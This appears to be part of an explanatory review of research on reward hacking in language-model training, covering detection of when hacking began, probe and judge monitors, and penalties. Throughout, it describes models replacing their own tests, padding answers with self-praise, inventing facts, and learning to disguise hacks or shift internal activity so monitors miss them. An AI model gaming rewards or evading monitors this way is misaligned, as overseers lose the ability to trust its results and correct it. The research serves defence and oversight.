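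The benchmark also reports each model's win rate in hack-free games. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B had similar overall hack rates, 8.5 and 9.0 percent, but GPT-5.4 won 52.3 percent of its hack-free games and Gemma 39.6 percent. This win rate may overstate the ability of models that hack mostly when a game is difficult, because their hack-free games will be the easier ones. A flag also isn't proof of intentional cheating, since a model may open a file while exploring or trigger a bug by accident.

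### Finding when the exploit began

To retrain an agent from a point before the exploit, investigators have to know when the exploit began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built training runs in which they could measure this. One language model graded each answer normally. Another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a planted feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. They trained the agent on the total but tracked the two parts separately.

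They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which both the bonus added enough to the average reward and the planted feature was common enough among the highest-scoring answers. Because "enough" is a judgement call, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result. They then tested an AI detector that saw the tasks, answers, grading criteria and total scores, but not the bonus.

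| Task and planted feature | Start of hacking (range) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Following instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Following instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Medical answers, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Medical answers, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Medical answers, blessings | 68 (68–79) | 75 |

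The detector compared early answers with late ones and then narrowed down the point of change. Its estimate was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A self-praising answer may look harmless alone, but the trend across answers reveals the hacking. All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

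Four of the six estimates were late. A developer who resumed training at the estimated step would often start from a model that had already begun to learn the exploit, so going back much further is safer.

Wang and colleagues also trained models with two other combinations of task and feature, and those models never learned to exploit the bonus. A run without exploits is therefore weak evidence that a grader has no flaw.

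The same experiments show why researchers need to choose the test of honest performance carefully. Before training, the model scored 31.7 on an instruction-following test. Training without a planted bonus raised this to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, a general test graded by another language model, the self-praising model scored higher than the cleanly trained one, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard grader gave higher scores for some of the same habits.

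### Intervening during training

Wong and colleagues studied what happens when developers leave a loophole open and try to stop the agent from learning to use it. In their main environment, the model earned 0.5 points for code that ran and 3 more for passing the tests, but it could replace the tests with its own. They tried two monitors, a probe (a small program that reads the model's internal activity) and a larger language model that judged the answers. They repeated each experiment ten times with the training data in a different order.

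Deducting points whenever a monitor raised an alarm did not stop most runs from ending in hacking, and the resulting models solved far fewer problems than models trained with the loophole closed.

The researchers also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. One with 70 percent accuracy matched or outperformed the real monitors, even though those were at least as accurate before training. This is probably because a model can learn which exploits a real monitor tends to miss, but random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

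The difficulty of the task also affects whether a hack earns more than honest code. Suppose a monitor is right 90 percent of the time and each alarm subtracts 3 points. A hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8 points on average. Honest code that always runs and solves a fraction *s* of the problems earns an average of 0.5 + 3*s* − 0.1 × 3, or 0.2 + 3*s*.

| Share of problems solved honestly | Average honest reward | Average reward for hacking |
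|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 35% | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 49% | 1.67 | 0.80 |

At the start, the model solved 20 percent of the problems in the hardest set and 49 percent in the easiest. Without a monitor, every run on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60 percent of runs on the easiest, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. The points in the table don't account for this difference, because an undetected hack always earns the full 3.5. Wong and colleagues suggest that easier problems give the model more correct answers to learn from before it discovers the loophole.

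They then combined easier problems, more sensitive alarms and either a better judge or a different use of the probe. In a medical environment that gave half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the improved judge cut hacking by 23.2 percentage points with no loss of performance. In another environment, where the model wrote biographies and could gain points by inventing facts, the improved judge cut hacking by 86.2 percentage points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68 percent of the examples in its training data but only about 30 percent of the hacks that appeared later.

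All of this comes from one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring is no substitute for designing the environment carefully. If developers know that an agent can replace its tests, they should run them somewhere the agent can't reach.

### When a penalty hides the exploit

Penalising an exploit can make it harder to see, even if the agent isn't trying to hide it. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 runs, 90 of them obviously, and a monitor catches only those 90. The other 10 keep their full reward, so training makes the less obvious kind of cheating more common.

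Wong and colleagues observed this with both monitors. Models trained against the judge more often added text that made their hacks look legitimate. Models trained against the probe first used hacks that it already tended to miss. After hacking had become common, the models' internal activity changed so that the probe was less likely to detect the hacks.

A second judge may not solve the problem. In three runs, the judge used in training became 43 percent less accurate, and three judges that were not used in training became 30 to 34 percent less accurate on the same models.

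Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking. Larger ones suppressed it but put more pressure on the model to avoid detection. With the largest penalties, which were scaled to the monitor's suspicion score, the model collapsed into giving almost only wrong answers in 40 percent of runs.

Developers can instead discard the suspicious runs so the model learns nothing from them. When Wong and colleagues did this with the probe, the model's internal activity no longer shifted to avoid it, but some models still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Discarding runs did not help when they used the judge.

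A low hack rate can also be misleading, because the model's internal activity may still have shifted. The researchers built another probe from examples of this exploit, taken from three earlier training runs. When they repeated those three runs with the probe in place, hacking never took hold and the internal activity didn't shift. In seven new runs, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activity shifted about as much as it had with the original probe.

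Developers need at least one check that doesn't affect the reward. A planted exploit, such as a forbidden file, would work well because software can record whether the agent opened it, no matter how innocent the agent's answer looks. If developers start deducting points for opening the file, they will need a different check.
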